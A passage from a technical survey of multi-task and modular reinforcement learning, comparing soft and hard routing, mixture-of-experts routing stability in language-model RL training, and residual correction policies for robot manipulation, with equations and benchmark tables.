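| Multi-head network | 85.0 | 35.5 | 67.4 | 34.2 |
| Mixture of four experts | 42.8 | 36.1 | 40.0 | 37.5 |
| Hard routing | 20.8 | 22.9 | 27.0 | 29.1 |
| Soft modularization, 2 layers of 2 | 87.0 | 59.5 | 71.8 | 60.4 |
| Soft modularization, 4 layers of 4 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 68.4 | 61.0 |

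With ten tasks, soft modularization was only slightly better than the multi-head network. With 50 tasks and fixed goals, it scored 60.0% against the multi-head network's 35.5%, with half as many training samples. It also beat the mixture of four experts, which scored 36.1%. This fits the idea that the useful module is smaller than a full policy, although soft modularization and the mixture of experts also differ in how many times they route.

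Part of the gap came from network size. The smallest multi-head network already had 1.2 times as many parameters as the modular one, but making it larger still helped. With 3.3 times as many parameters, it scored 50.7%, which closed more than half of the gap. With 4.2 times as many, it scored 50.3%, so extra size had stopped helping in that setup.

Separate policies for each task still outperformed the shared network on MT10 with varied goals, 78.5% to 71.8%. They used far more training examples and parameters in total, so the 6.7-point gap is the performance lost by sharing one network to save on both.

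The hard router's poor scores are difficult to interpret. Yang and colleagues concede that this router was a lookup table that received the task's identity but not the state, so it had to use the same modules to reach for an object and to carry it. Their own method also did much worse on MT10 when they removed the loss weights and hid the state from the soft router. The comparison changed two things at once, and hiding the state may account for much of the difference.

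### Sharing representations or parameters

Soft modularization does not stop two modules from learning the same thing. Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo (2023), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Orthogonal Experts*, prevent this with a geometric rule. Their method, MOORE, has $k$ experts, each of which turns the state into a list of numbers $u_i$. These experts are modules, since a further network has to turn their combined output into an action. Before combining the lists, MOORE removes from each one whatever overlaps with the earlier ones:

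$$v_i = u_i - \sum_{j<i} \frac{\langle v_j, u_i\rangle}{\langle v_j, v_j\rangle}\, v_j.$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which measures overlap. If the first expert outputs $(1, 0)$ and the second outputs $(0.8, 0.6)$, the second keeps only $(0, 0.6)$. The procedure, called Gram-Schmidt, then scales each result to length 1. The policy for task $c$ is

$$\pi(a \mid s, c) = f_\theta(V_s\, w_c),$$

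where $V_s$ contains the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$ as columns, $w_c$ holds the task's weights, and $f_\theta$ produces the action. The experts respond to the state, but the weights depend only on the task. The mixture therefore stays the same throughout an episode, whereas in soft modularization it can change at every step.

*PaCo* (2022) combines parameters instead of outputs. It stores $K$ full sets of network parameters as the columns of a matrix $\Phi$, and builds the network for task $\tau$ by mixing them:

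$$\theta_\tau = \Phi\, w_\tau.$$

Once the task is known, mixing the modules' parameters gives one ordinary network. Its output can differ from a mixture of the modules' outputs. Suppose two modules multiply their input by 1 and by −1 and then apply ReLU. For an input of 1 they output 1 and 0, so an equal mixture of their outputs is 0.5. An equal mixture of their parameters is 0, which gives an output of 0. Each column of $\Phi$ has enough parameters for a complete policy, but no column has to perform any task by itself.

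The PaCo equation also covers a single network shared by all tasks (one column) and a separate policy for each task (one column per task, with no mixing). Between these extremes, the tasks share the columns but keep separate weights, which makes it easier to keep a failure on one task from affecting the others. If a task's loss exceeds a threshold, PaCo leaves that task out of the shared update and restarts its weights $w_\tau$ from a random blend of the weights of tasks still below it. Soft modularization cannot isolate and reset one task as cleanly, because its weights come from a router that all the tasks share.

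On MT10 with varied goals, PaCo with five columns scored 85.4%. Without its two safeguards, leaving out failing tasks and restarting their weights, it scored 71.6%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points across ten seeds. Leaving out failing tasks without restarting their weights gave 76.0%, so the safeguards mattered at least as much as the mixing. Using three columns gave 74.4%, and using eight gave 81.0%. The best result, 88.9%, came from ten columns with each task starting on its own column, which is a reason to doubt that sharing from the outset helped most.

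In the same tests, soft modularization scored 63.0% and the multi-head network 62.0%, so the small lead that Yang and colleagues had found on ten tasks almost disappeared. Separately trained policies reached 61.9% with 2 million steps per task and about 95% with 5 million. Whether sharing beats separate policies therefore depends heavily on the number of training steps.

MOORE scored 88.7% on MT10 and 72.9% on MT50, compared with PaCo's 57.3% on MT50. Hendawy and colleagues took the competing scores from the earlier paper. The ranking changed when McLean and colleagues retrained MOORE, PaCo and soft modularization on Meta-World's newer rewards. Soft modularization then scored slightly higher than MOORE and much higher than PaCo.

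Comparing MOORE with the same network without the Gram-Schmidt step is a better test of its central idea. MOORE learned faster on MT10 and finished well ahead on MT50. In seven small maze tasks, four orthogonal experts did about as well as eight ordinary ones. The drawback is that every expert has to run at every step. Hendawy and colleagues suggest, as future work, selecting only a few of the orthogonal experts, which would mean a return to hard routing.

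### The 2020 argument against hard routing

Yang and colleagues had a theoretical objection to hard routing as well as poor results. Suppose a router picks module $k$ at random with learned probability $\rho(k \mid s)$. A slight change in the probabilities usually leaves the chosen module the same, so no derivative runs from the action back to the router. The router has to learn by trial and error, as a policy does:

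$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[G \sum_t \nabla \log \rho(k_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $G$ is the return of the whole episode. A good return makes every choice along the way more probable, including those that did not matter. Yang and colleagues argued that training a router and a policy together in this way causes "exponentially higher variance" in the gradient, and that hard routing is therefore infeasible in reinforcement learning.

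The concern about noise is reasonable, but the formula does not imply that the variance grows exponentially. The number of possible paths through an episode does grow exponentially with its length, since four modules in each of four layers give the router $4^4 = 256$ paths at every step. However, each term $\nabla \log \rho(k_t \mid s_t)$ averages zero given everything that happened before it, so the cross terms between different steps cancel and the variance of the sum grows only in proportion to the number of choices. If the return and the individual terms are bounded, the variance of the whole estimate also grows at most linearly with the number of choices.

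Yang and colleagues did not measure the gradient variance. One reviewer of *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization* asked for this analysis and pointed out that the success curves for hard and soft routing varied by similar amounts on the fixed-goal tasks (NeurIPS, 2020). The reviewer found that Yang and colleagues' reply did not address the concern. Variation between three training runs is only a rough guide to gradient variance, but nothing in the experiments supported the stronger claim.

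### Top-k routing in language models

Many large language models now use hard-routed experts, and developers train these models with reinforcement learning. A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). In a typical setup, the model writes a complete answer to a mathematics problem and receives a reward if the answer is correct.

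Inside such a model, each mixture-of-experts layer has a router that gives every expert $i$ a score $s_i$ and activates only the $K$ highest-scoring experts. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, write the layer as

$$g_i = \frac{I_i\, e^{s_i}}{\sum_j I_j\, e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_i g_i\, E_i(x),$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $I_i$ is 1 for the chosen experts and 0 for the rest. This is *top-k routing*. Other models compute the weights slightly differently. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for example, describes a sigmoid function in place of the exponential, and an adjustment during training that keeps the load on the experts balanced. Without a balanced load, the router can collapse onto a few experts.

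These experts are modules rather than full policies. Each expert transforms a list of numbers in one layer, and many later layers process the result before the model outputs a token. An expert cannot answer a question by itself, whereas the complete language models that Router-R1 coordinates can.

Top-k routing is popular because it saves computation. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which appears in many of the experiments below, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Soft routing would have to run all of the model's experts for each token.

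Reinforcement learning on such models shows that hard routing is feasible, but this only partly answers the 2020 argument. A top-k router picks the experts with the highest scores instead of sampling them, and the weights $g_i$ still pass gradients to the router for the chosen experts, so the router doesn't have to learn from returns alone. It has also learned to route from large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. The language model results provide little evidence about the harder problem of a robot that starts with random weights and must learn both its modules and its routes from reward.

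### Why the chosen experts change

Top-k routing has its own source of instability, because a small change in scores can change which experts the router chooses. Suppose a router chooses two of three experts, whose outputs are 1, 3 and −3. With scores of 2.000, 1.001 and 1.000, it chooses the first two with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 1.54. If rounding lowers the second score to 0.999, it chooses the first and third, and the output drops to −0.08. Soft routing over all three would give about 0.58 in both cases.

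Such rounding differences are common because one program usually generates the answers and another computes the gradients. The two programs may add numbers in a different order or store them at different precision. To measure the effect, Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems, then passed the same text through the training program with the same model weights. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer. The difference between the two programs' probability distributions, measured by KL divergence, was more than twice as large as for a smaller model without experts.

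Learning also changes the routes. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that about 10% of the experts activated for the same answer were different after a single update. Training programs often split a large batch of answers into smaller ones and update the model after each, so the later batches contain answers from an older version of the model. Some systems also generate answers while training continues, which is known as asynchronous training.

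Algorithms correct for old data with an *importance ratio*. For the token $y_t$ that the model produced, it is

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid \text{text so far})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid \text{text so far})}.$$

If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the new one gives it 0.2, the token counts half as much. Most algorithms also *clip* the ratio, which means they ignore tokens whose probability has already moved too far in the direction of the update.

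Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the full ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{sample}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{sample}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}}.$$

The superscripts show which program computed each probability. The first factor measures differences between the two programs, and the second measures how much the model has changed. A switch of experts can disturb either factor. The ratio then compares two different sub-networks, and the update may train experts that did not help produce the answer. In one unstable run by Ma and colleagues, the two programs' probabilities eventually differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens.

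### Averaging or reducing the ratios

One remedy is to stop relying on the ratio of each token. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* introduced GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole answer $y$ of length $|y|$:

$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{1/|y|} = \left(\prod_{t} \rho_t\right)^{1/|y|}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose a four-token answer has ratios of 2, 0.5, 1 and 1. A token-level method gives the tokens very different weights and may clip the first one, while GSPO gives the whole answer a ratio of 1. The root is essential because the plain product of thousands of ratios can become enormous or shrink almost to zero, and its variance can grow exponentially.

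Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same question and applies its ratios token by token. GSPO trained stably and reached higher scores with the same computation, while GRPO needed extra help with routing to converge normally. They explain that a change of experts can greatly alter the probability of a single token without much effect on the probability of the whole answer.

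GSPO's benefit may come from its clipping rather than from the importance ratio itself. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested GSPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without its importance weights, keeping the clipping in both cases, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This is plausible, since GSPO's clipping limits are 0.9997 and 1.0004. Ratios so close to 1 hardly change an answer's weight, but the limits determine which answers contribute to the update.

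GSPO does not look at the router. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, multiply each token's ratio by a factor that falls as its routing changes:

$$\gamma_t = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{LK}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\log r_{\text{new}}(e_{l,k}) - \log r_{\text{old}}(e_{l,k})\big|\Big).$$

Here $e_{l,k}$ is one of the $K$ experts that the old model used in layer $l$, and $r$ is the probability the router assigns to it. If all of these probabilities halve, $\gamma_t$ is 0.5. A lower limit on $\gamma_t$ keeps tokens from losing almost all their influence, and setting it as low as 0.2 slowed learning. The algorithm has to treat $\gamma_t$ as a constant. When Zhang and colleagues let gradients pass through it, a small test model collapsed after about 40 steps.

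This method, RSPO, averaged 77.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 76.4% for GSPO and 71.5% for GRPO. The model scored 74.2% before training, so GRPO made it worse. The difference between RSPO and GSPO is small, and most of the benchmarks were scored on one answer per problem.

### Replaying the recorded routes

Another remedy records which experts the model used and forces the update to use them again. Ma and colleagues call their version Rollout Routing Replay, or R3. It takes the choices $I_i$ from the program that generated the answer but computes the weights from the training program's current scores:

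$$g_i^{\text{replay}} = \frac{I_i^{\text{sample}}\, e^{s_i^{\text{train}}}}{\sum_j I_j^{\text{sample}}\, e^{s_j^{\text{train}}}}.$$

The router can therefore still learn how to weight the experts, but it cannot change which experts are used during that update. An earlier version, R2, records the choices that the old model makes in the training program. This removes the effect of model updates on the routes but leaves the differences between the two programs.

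R3 halved the gap between the two programs' probabilities, leaving it close to the gap in a model without experts. Ma and colleagues then trained a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B for up to 180 steps, with one update per batch of answers. GRPO collapsed at step 60, after a best average score of 62.2% on four mathematics benchmarks. Adding truncated importance sampling (TIS), which caps large ratios between the two programs' probabilities, delayed the collapse to step 105 and raised the best score to 66.2%. With R3 instead of TIS, training did not collapse and the score reached 71.8%. Using both gave 70.1%. R3 also raised the score on a set of software repair tasks from 31.8% to 38.6%, and it slowed training by about 3%.

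*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also describes replay as crucial for stable reinforcement learning and reports that DeepSeek has used it since an earlier release, V3-0324. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls replay the most important change for stability that is specific to mixture-of-experts models. ZAYA1-8B activates only one expert per layer, so switching experts replaces the layer's entire expert computation.

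However, replay trains the updated model as though it kept the old routes, when it would normally choose some new experts and will do so when people use it. Zheng and colleagues argue that this changes the policy being optimized, and they studied the trade-off in experiments that took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. With one update per batch, R3 gave no improvement over a basic policy gradient that corrected for differences between the programs. With several updates per batch, training needed both replay and clipping to remain stable. R2 worked better with two updates, and R3 with four or eight. Their explanation is that the distortion from replay outweighs its benefit when the data are fresh, but the benefit becomes larger than the distortion as the data age.

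This contradicts the finding by Ma and colleagues that R3 helps even with one update per batch. Zheng and colleagues suggest the results differ because Ma's runs were short and generated answers at higher numerical precision, which made the two programs differ less.

### Newer work on router drift

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, examine the cost of replay more closely. If the current router would choose an expert that the recorded route leaves out, replay gives that expert no gradient from the token. Correcting token probabilities cannot solve this, because two routes can lead to the same probabilities while training different experts. Their method, RDC, leaves the routes alone and discards the answers whose routing has changed most. For each layer $l$ it computes

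$$d_l(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_e \big|u_l^{\text{sample}}(e) - u_l^{\text{train}}(e)\big|,$$

where $u_l(e)$ is the share of the answer's expert choices that went to expert $e$. If 10% of the choices move from one expert to another, $d_l$ is 0.1. RDC averages this over the layers and drops the 8% of answers with the highest scores, comparing only answers of similar length. The score can miss some changes. If one token switches from expert 1 to expert 2 and another makes the opposite switch, the totals stay the same.

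Jin and colleagues always combined RDC with TIS. The table shows Qwen3-30B-A3B's best scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two sets of competition mathematics problems, when they trained it in three ways.

| AIME 2024 / AIME 2025 (%) | 1 update per batch | 16 updates per batch | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.7 / 65.2 | 53.4 / 40.0 | 63.4 / 50.7 |
| GRPO with R3 | 74.9 / 65.4 | 61.0 / 48.7 | 68.7 / 53.1 |
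| GRPO with TIS | 80.0 / 71.3 | 70.6 / 62.9 | 65.0 / 54.8 |
| GRPO with TIS and RDC | 78.5 / 72.4 | 77.0 / 67.2 | 71.2 / 59.6 |

The first column fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that replay helps little when the data are fresh. Adding RDC to TIS helps more as the data get older. But Jin and colleagues did not test R3 together with TIS. They also did not compare RDC with discarding 8% of the answers at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from identifying the right answers to drop.

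Two other recent reports suggest that the benefit of replay depends on the training system. *Relax* (2026) found that R3 reduced the mismatch in token probabilities by about 38%, but rewards followed the same course with and without it, so a smaller mismatch does not necessarily mean that a model will learn better. *Miles v0.1* (2026) warns that R3 may do little in asynchronous training, where many other things also cause mismatches between the two programs.

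*PR2* (2026) adds a small predictor to the router to make the recorded routes less outdated. The predictor estimates which experts the updated model would select. The model uses those experts while it generates an answer, and the update then replays them.

Contrary to the 2020 warning about random routing, *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately varies the choice of experts while the model generates answers, to explore different paths through the network. It then replays those paths during training so that each answer trains the experts that produced it.

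## A fixed base policy with learned local corrections

When a router and its modules learn together, each has to adapt to changes in the other. A designer who already has a working policy can avoid this by freezing it and training only a small addition. The argument is that a competent policy already gets most of the task right. A robot arm that misses a socket by a few millimeters has still found the plug, grasped it and carried it almost to the socket. Retraining the whole policy uses experience on those steps and risks making them worse, when only the final alignment needs to change.

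Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Policy Decorator* that a policy that copies demonstrations makes small errors, which carry it into situations the demonstrations didn't cover, where it makes larger ones. The robot may end up far off course even though a slight adjustment at the right moment would have kept it on track. They found that only a few critical states needed adjusting, so a small network may be enough to correct even a very large base policy.

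### The residual policy

Adding a learned correction to a fixed controller is an old idea, which Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, trace back to 1988. Two groups independently brought it into deep reinforcement learning in 2018. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, train only the parameters $\theta$ of the residual policy in the sum $a_t = \pi_{\text{base}}(s_t) + \pi_{\text{res},\theta}(s_t)$. Since the base policy does not depend on $\theta$, it drops out of the derivative:

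$$\nabla_\theta a_t = \nabla_\theta \pi_{\text{res},\theta}(s_t).$$

With a critic $Q$, the update direction is then

$$\nabla_\theta J \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_{\text{base}}(s)+\pi_{\text{res},\theta}(s)}\;\nabla_\theta \pi_{\text{res},\theta}(s)\Big].$$

The first factor is how the estimated value would change if the executed action changed slightly. The second is how the residual policy's parameters affect that action. Neither requires a derivative of the base policy, so the base policy can be anything that returns an action, such as a neural network, a hand-written program, a table of stored actions or a planner that searches ahead.

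The base policy can also count as part of the environment. If $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$, the residual policy faces a new environment with

$$T_{\text{res}}(s' \mid s, a) = T\big(s' \mid s,\; \pi_{\text{base}}(s) + a\big).$$

This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so the usual algorithms for continuous actions apply. If the correction has no size limit, it can turn the base into any other policy, including the best one $\pi^*$, by learning $\pi^* - \pi_{\text{base}}$. The base's benefit therefore has to come from a better starting point or an easier learning problem.

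Silver and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms whose base policies had different faults. The approximate success rates for five of the six tasks were:

| Task | Fault in the base policy | Base alone | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | Planner uses coarse actions and a short search | 50% | 100% |
| Push a slippery block | Designed for higher friction | 45% | 100% |
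| Pick up and place a block | Overshoots and oscillates | 50% | 100% |
| Drag a block with a hook | Sensitive to sensor noise | 15% | 80% |
| Drag varied objects with a hook | Designed for a cube on a smooth table | 55% | Just under 80% |

Learning from scratch eventually solved the first three tasks but made no real progress with the hook. To find out why the correction helped, Silver and colleagues also trained a full policy from scratch, using the base policy only to suggest actions to try. This control usually did better than learning from scratch alone but worse than the correction, so better exploration explains part of the gain. But the control also did poorly on the noisy hook task. Silver and colleagues suggest that correcting the base policy may be easier than learning the whole task.

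*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Johannink, Bahl et al., 2018) tested a physical arm that had to insert a block between two standing blocks without tipping them over. A conventional controller handled the arm's path, which is easy to model, and a correction trained by reinforcement learning handled contact and friction, which are harder to model. With the standing blocks aligned, the controller succeeded in all 20 trials with or without the correction. When the standing blocks were rotated at random, the controller succeeded in 2 of 20 trials alone and in 15 of 20 with the correction, which had learned to nudge the blocks into place. Training the correction took about three hours on the robot.

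### Starting from zero

A residual policy with random initial weights would add random movements to a good policy. Silver and colleagues prevent this by initializing the weights of its last layer to zero. If that layer computes $w \cdot h$ from the previous layer's features $h$, its output is zero when $w = 0$, so the agent starts out behaving exactly like the base policy. It can still learn, because the derivative of the output with respect to $w$ is $h$, which is generally not zero.

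The critic can still spoil this start because it begins with random weights, and its first gradients may push the correction in the wrong direction. Silver and colleagues therefore trained the critic alone until its error fell below a threshold. Performance still dipped early in training. Adjusting the threshold made the dip smaller but hardly changed how long the agent took to master the task.

Exploration causes trouble too, since the learning algorithm tries random variations around the correction even when its average is zero. In tasks that need precision, Yuan and colleagues found that these variations often made the agent fail every time. If the only reward is for success, the agent then has nothing to learn from. Their method, Policy Decorator, limits the correction to

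$$a_{\text{res}} = \alpha \tanh(u), \qquad u \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(s), \sigma_\theta(s)^2\big).$$

The residual network outputs the mean $\mu_\theta$ and spread $\sigma_\theta$ of a random number $u$, and $\tanh$ squeezes $u into the range from −1 to 1, so no part of the action can change by more than $\alpha$. Policy Decorator also introduces the correction gradually. At training step $t$, the agent uses it with probability $\min(t/H, 1)$ and otherwise follows the base policy alone. Setting $H$ too low could make training fail completely, while setting it high only slowed learning.

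### What a bounded correction can reach

Suppose the base action is 0.80 and the correction can be at most 0.10 in either direction. The agent can then execute any action from 0.70 to 0.90. If the best action is 0.86, the residual policy can learn to add 0.06, but if the best action is 0.30, the closest the agent can get is 0.70.

The two cases are different kinds of mistake. An action of 0.80 instead of 0.86 might take the robot past an obstacle on the correct side but slightly too close. An action of 0.30 might take it past on the wrong side. The base has then chosen the wrong plan, and no single correction within the limit can fix that. Small corrections over many steps can move the robot to a place where the base chooses differently, but the base may also keep steering back toward its original plan.

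A limit of 0.50 would let the agent reach 0.30, but it would then have to explore a range five times as wide, and most of the extra actions would be worse than the base's own. Yuan and colleagues found that limits that were too small could reduce final performance, while limits that were too large slowed learning. Still, any limit from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually gave similar success at pushing a chair, as did any limit from 0.03 to 0.1 at stacking cubes.

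Correcting the values of actions avoids this restriction. Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, learn a term $\delta_\theta$ that they add to existing Q-values:

$$Q(s,a) \approx Q_{\text{base}}(s,a) + \delta_\theta(s,a).$$

Suppose the base value is 1.00 for action 0.80 and 0.95 for action 0.30. Adding 0.10 to the value of the second action makes it the better choice, so a small correction to a value can cause a large change in behavior. In one of the two applications tested, a car had to avoid several pedestrians, and the base values came from solving the problem for one pedestrian at a time. The corrected values worked much better than the base values and also beat a network trained on the full problem. However, the base has to supply a value for every action, which a hand-written controller or an imitation policy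 usually cannot do.

### What the critic and the residual policy should see

If the base policy always gives the same action in the same state, the state and the correction together determine what the robot does. A critic can then score the correction alone, and Johannink and colleagues stored only the correction in their training data. But many newer base policies are random. Such a policy may output 0.80 once and 0.84 the next time in the same state, so adding a correction of 0.06 gives 0.86 or 0.90. A critic that receives only the correction has to average over the two outcomes.

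Giving the critic the base action and the correction as separate inputs supplies the missing information, but the critic then has to learn from data that 0.80 + 0.06 and 0.84 + 0.02 have the same physical effect. A critic that scores the sum, $Q(s,\, a_{\text{base}} + a_{\text{res}})$, has this equivalence built in.

Yuan and colleagues compared all three options and got the best results with the sum. In *RFS*, Su, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference when they trained a physical robot hand on 50 human corrections, with no further practice on the robot. The critic that scored the sum worked, but the robot never succeeded with either of the others. If the base policy plans several actions ahead, the sum can still omit relevant information, because the rest of the plan also affects what happens next.

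There is less agreement on whether the residual policy itself should receive the base action as input. This input is redundant if the base policy is predictable, but if the base policy is random or plans ahead, it identifies the action being corrected. *From Imitation to Refinement* (Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues, 2024) includes it, while Yuan and colleagues usually got better results without it.

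### Correcting policies learned from demonstrations

Yuan and colleagues applied Policy Decorator to two kinds of imitation policy that are hard to fine-tune directly. Behavior Transformer picks from a set of action clusters and then adds an offset, and the clustering step has no derivative. Diffusion Policy turns random noise into a sequence of actions and learns from examples of correct actions, which reinforcement learning does not provide. Across eight simulated tasks, including inserting a peg with 3 millimeters of clearance, the corrections gave both policies near-perfect success rates when the agent had exact information about the state. The combined policies also kept the smooth motion of the demonstrations, while policies trained purely by reinforcement learning moved jerkily.

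Much of this success depended on controlling exploration. An ordinary residual policy, without the limit or the gradual introduction, improved Diffusion Policy on only three of six tasks and performed poorly when added to Behavior Transformer.

Ankile and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that many imitation policies predict a *chunk* of future actions and carry out several of them before using a new observation. Their base policy predicted 32 actions and executed 8, so on most tasks the arm moved for 0.8 seconds without reacting to what happened. Chunking helps with long tasks but hurts at moments such as an insertion. More demonstrations did not solve the problem, and on a task of attaching a table leg, success leveled off at about 80% even with 100,000 demonstrations.

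Their method, ResiP, adds a correction at every step $i$ within the chunk:

$$a_{t+i} = a^{\text{base}}_{t+i} + \pi_{\text{res}}\big(s_{t+i},\, a^{\text{base}}_{t+i}\big).$$

The base policy acts as a planner, and the residual policy adjusts its actions as they are carried out. Starting from 50 demonstrations per task, ResiP raised the success rate from 54% to 98% on the table leg task, from 7% to 97% on lamp assembly, and from 5% to 99% on putting a peg in a hole. When the objects' starting positions varied more, it reached 70% to 77% on the three furniture tasks. These figures are somewhat high because they come from the best saved version of each method.

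The base policy succeeded 5% of the time, and most of its failures came from slight imprecision rather than a wrong plan. Whether a correction can help depends on how far the base's actions are from good ones, which the success rate measures poorly.

ResiP's residual policy also received the exact positions of all the objects in the simulation, which a real robot doesn't have. To move the skill to a physical arm, Ankile and colleagues recorded successful simulated runs and trained a new camera-based Diffusion Policy to imitate both those runs and a few real demonstrations. The separate correction helped during training, but the arm ran a single network.

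*Residual Compliant Policy* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) kept the base policy and the learned correction separate on the physical robot. The robot's arm flips and pushes objects using a controller that acts like a spring, pushing harder the farther the arm is from its target position. The residual policy shifts the target, and a shift of $\Delta x$ at stiffness $K$ changes the steady contact force by $K\,\Delta x$, so a small shift can change the force a lot when the stiffness is high. In 40 trials with unfamiliar object positions, the base policy succeeded 35 times and the corrected policy succeeded every time.

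### Steering the input of a generative policy

If the base policy turns random noise into actions, a learned *steering policy* can also change its behavior by choosing that noise, without changing the base policy's weights. Suppose that in some state, half of the possible noise values lead to an action of 0.80 and half lead to 0.30. The steering policy can learn to choose noise that leads to 0.30. It can therefore switch between plans, which a small correction to the output cannot do, but it can only select actions that the base policy can generate. If the best action is 0.36, steering alone reaches 0.30, and adding a correction of 0.06 produces the best action.

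Su and colleagues combine both in Residual Flow Steering (RFS). Their base is a flow-matching policy, which turns noise into an action by following a learned direction of change over several small steps. One new policy $\pi_{\text{RFS}}$ chooses the starting noise $w$ and the correction together:

$$a_t = F(s_t, w_t) + a_{\text{res},t}, \qquad (w_t, a_{\text{res},t}) \sim \pi_{\text{RFS}}(\cdot \mid s_t),$$

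where $F$ is the frozen base. They trained the base on about 400 demonstrations per task and compared the approaches on six simulated tasks for an arm with a multi-fingered hand.

| Success (%) | Grasp | Pick and place | Pack | Push, then grasp | Stack | Pour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 50 | 37 | 30 | 13 | 6 | 15 | 25 |
| Policy Decorator | 52 | 31 | 54 | 18 | 0 | 17 | 29 |
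| ResiP | 65 | 57 | 30 | 17 | 67 | 24 | 43 |
| Steering only | 73 | 69 | 64 | 43 | 14 | 27 | 48 |
| RFS | 90 | 94 | 78 | 72 | 95 | 87 | 86 |

The pattern fits the example. ResiP did far better than steering on stacking, which needs precision. Steering did better on pushing an object into position before grasping it, which depends more on the overall plan. On pouring, neither method alone exceeded 27%, but the two combined reached 87%. Policy Decorator did much worse here than in its own tests and fell below the base policy on two tasks, so the results of a correction method depend heavily on the base policy and the tuning.

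On a physical robot with unfamiliar objects, the base policy succeeded in 40% of pick-and-place trials. The success rate was 36% with corrections alone, 60% with steering alone, and 70% with both.

Limiting the size of corrections may also help preserve the variety in a base policy's behavior. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, point out that when a policy has several good ways of doing a task, reinforcement learning often reduces them to one. They say this applies to direct fine-tuning, corrections and steering, because none of these methods has an explicit mechanism for preserving variety. Yuan and colleagues, however, report that Policy Decorator does preserve the variety of its base. A tight limit on corrections may explain this. If the base outputs 0.80 half the time and 0.30 otherwise, a correction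 of at most 0.10 cannot merge the two, whereas a steering policy can learn to choose the same one every time.

### Corrections from motor sensors

The base policy may be right while the robot's body has changed. Motors heat up, and the same command then produces a weaker movement. Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, use the temperature, current and voltage readings that many motors already report. For each part $j$ of the action, their adapter computes

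$$a_j = \text{clip}\big(\gamma_j\, a_{\text{base},j} + \delta_j,\; -1,\; 1\big),$$

$$\gamma_j = 1 + 0.75\, g_j \tanh u_j, \qquad \delta_j = 0.30\, g_j \tanh v_j.$$

The network outputs $u_j$ and $v_j$, and the gate $g_j$ rises from 0 to 1 as the readings leave their normal range. Within that range $g_j$ is 0, so $\gamma_j = 1$, $\delta_j = 0$ and the base action is unchanged. The gate guarantees this permanently, not only at the start of training as zero initialization does.

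The adapter learns from calculated targets instead of rewards. If a hot motor delivers 80% of the commanded movement and the base policy outputs 0.40, the target command is 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.50. Hardware limits what a correction can do. If the motor delivers only half of the commanded movement and the base policy outputs 0.80, the required command would be 1.6, but the maximum is 1.

The adapter raised average success under simulated stress in all 18 combinations of policy and task that Sagar and Senanayake tried, but it did not help with every kind of stress. For one simple policy, success at lifting an object rose from 40% to 65% with hot motors but fell from 45% to 40% at low voltage. When the motors behaved differently from the model used in training, success rose from 25.6% to 31.8%, though the uncertainty range for that gain just included zero. On a physical arm with hot motors, success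 rose from 75% to 85% in one condition (two more successes in 20 trials) and from 70% to 85% in another (three more in 20).

### Learning from human takeovers

Reinforcement learning on a physical robot needs a reward and a lot of trial and error. Guo and colleagues replace both with a human operator who takes over when the robot is about to fail. The obvious training target for the correction is the difference between the operator's action and the base's action, $a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{base}}$. They prove that this goes wrong if the residual network also receives the base action as an input. Its error is

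$$\pi_{\text{res}} - (a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{base}}) = (a_{\text{base}} + \pi_{\text{res}}) - a_{\text{human}}.$$

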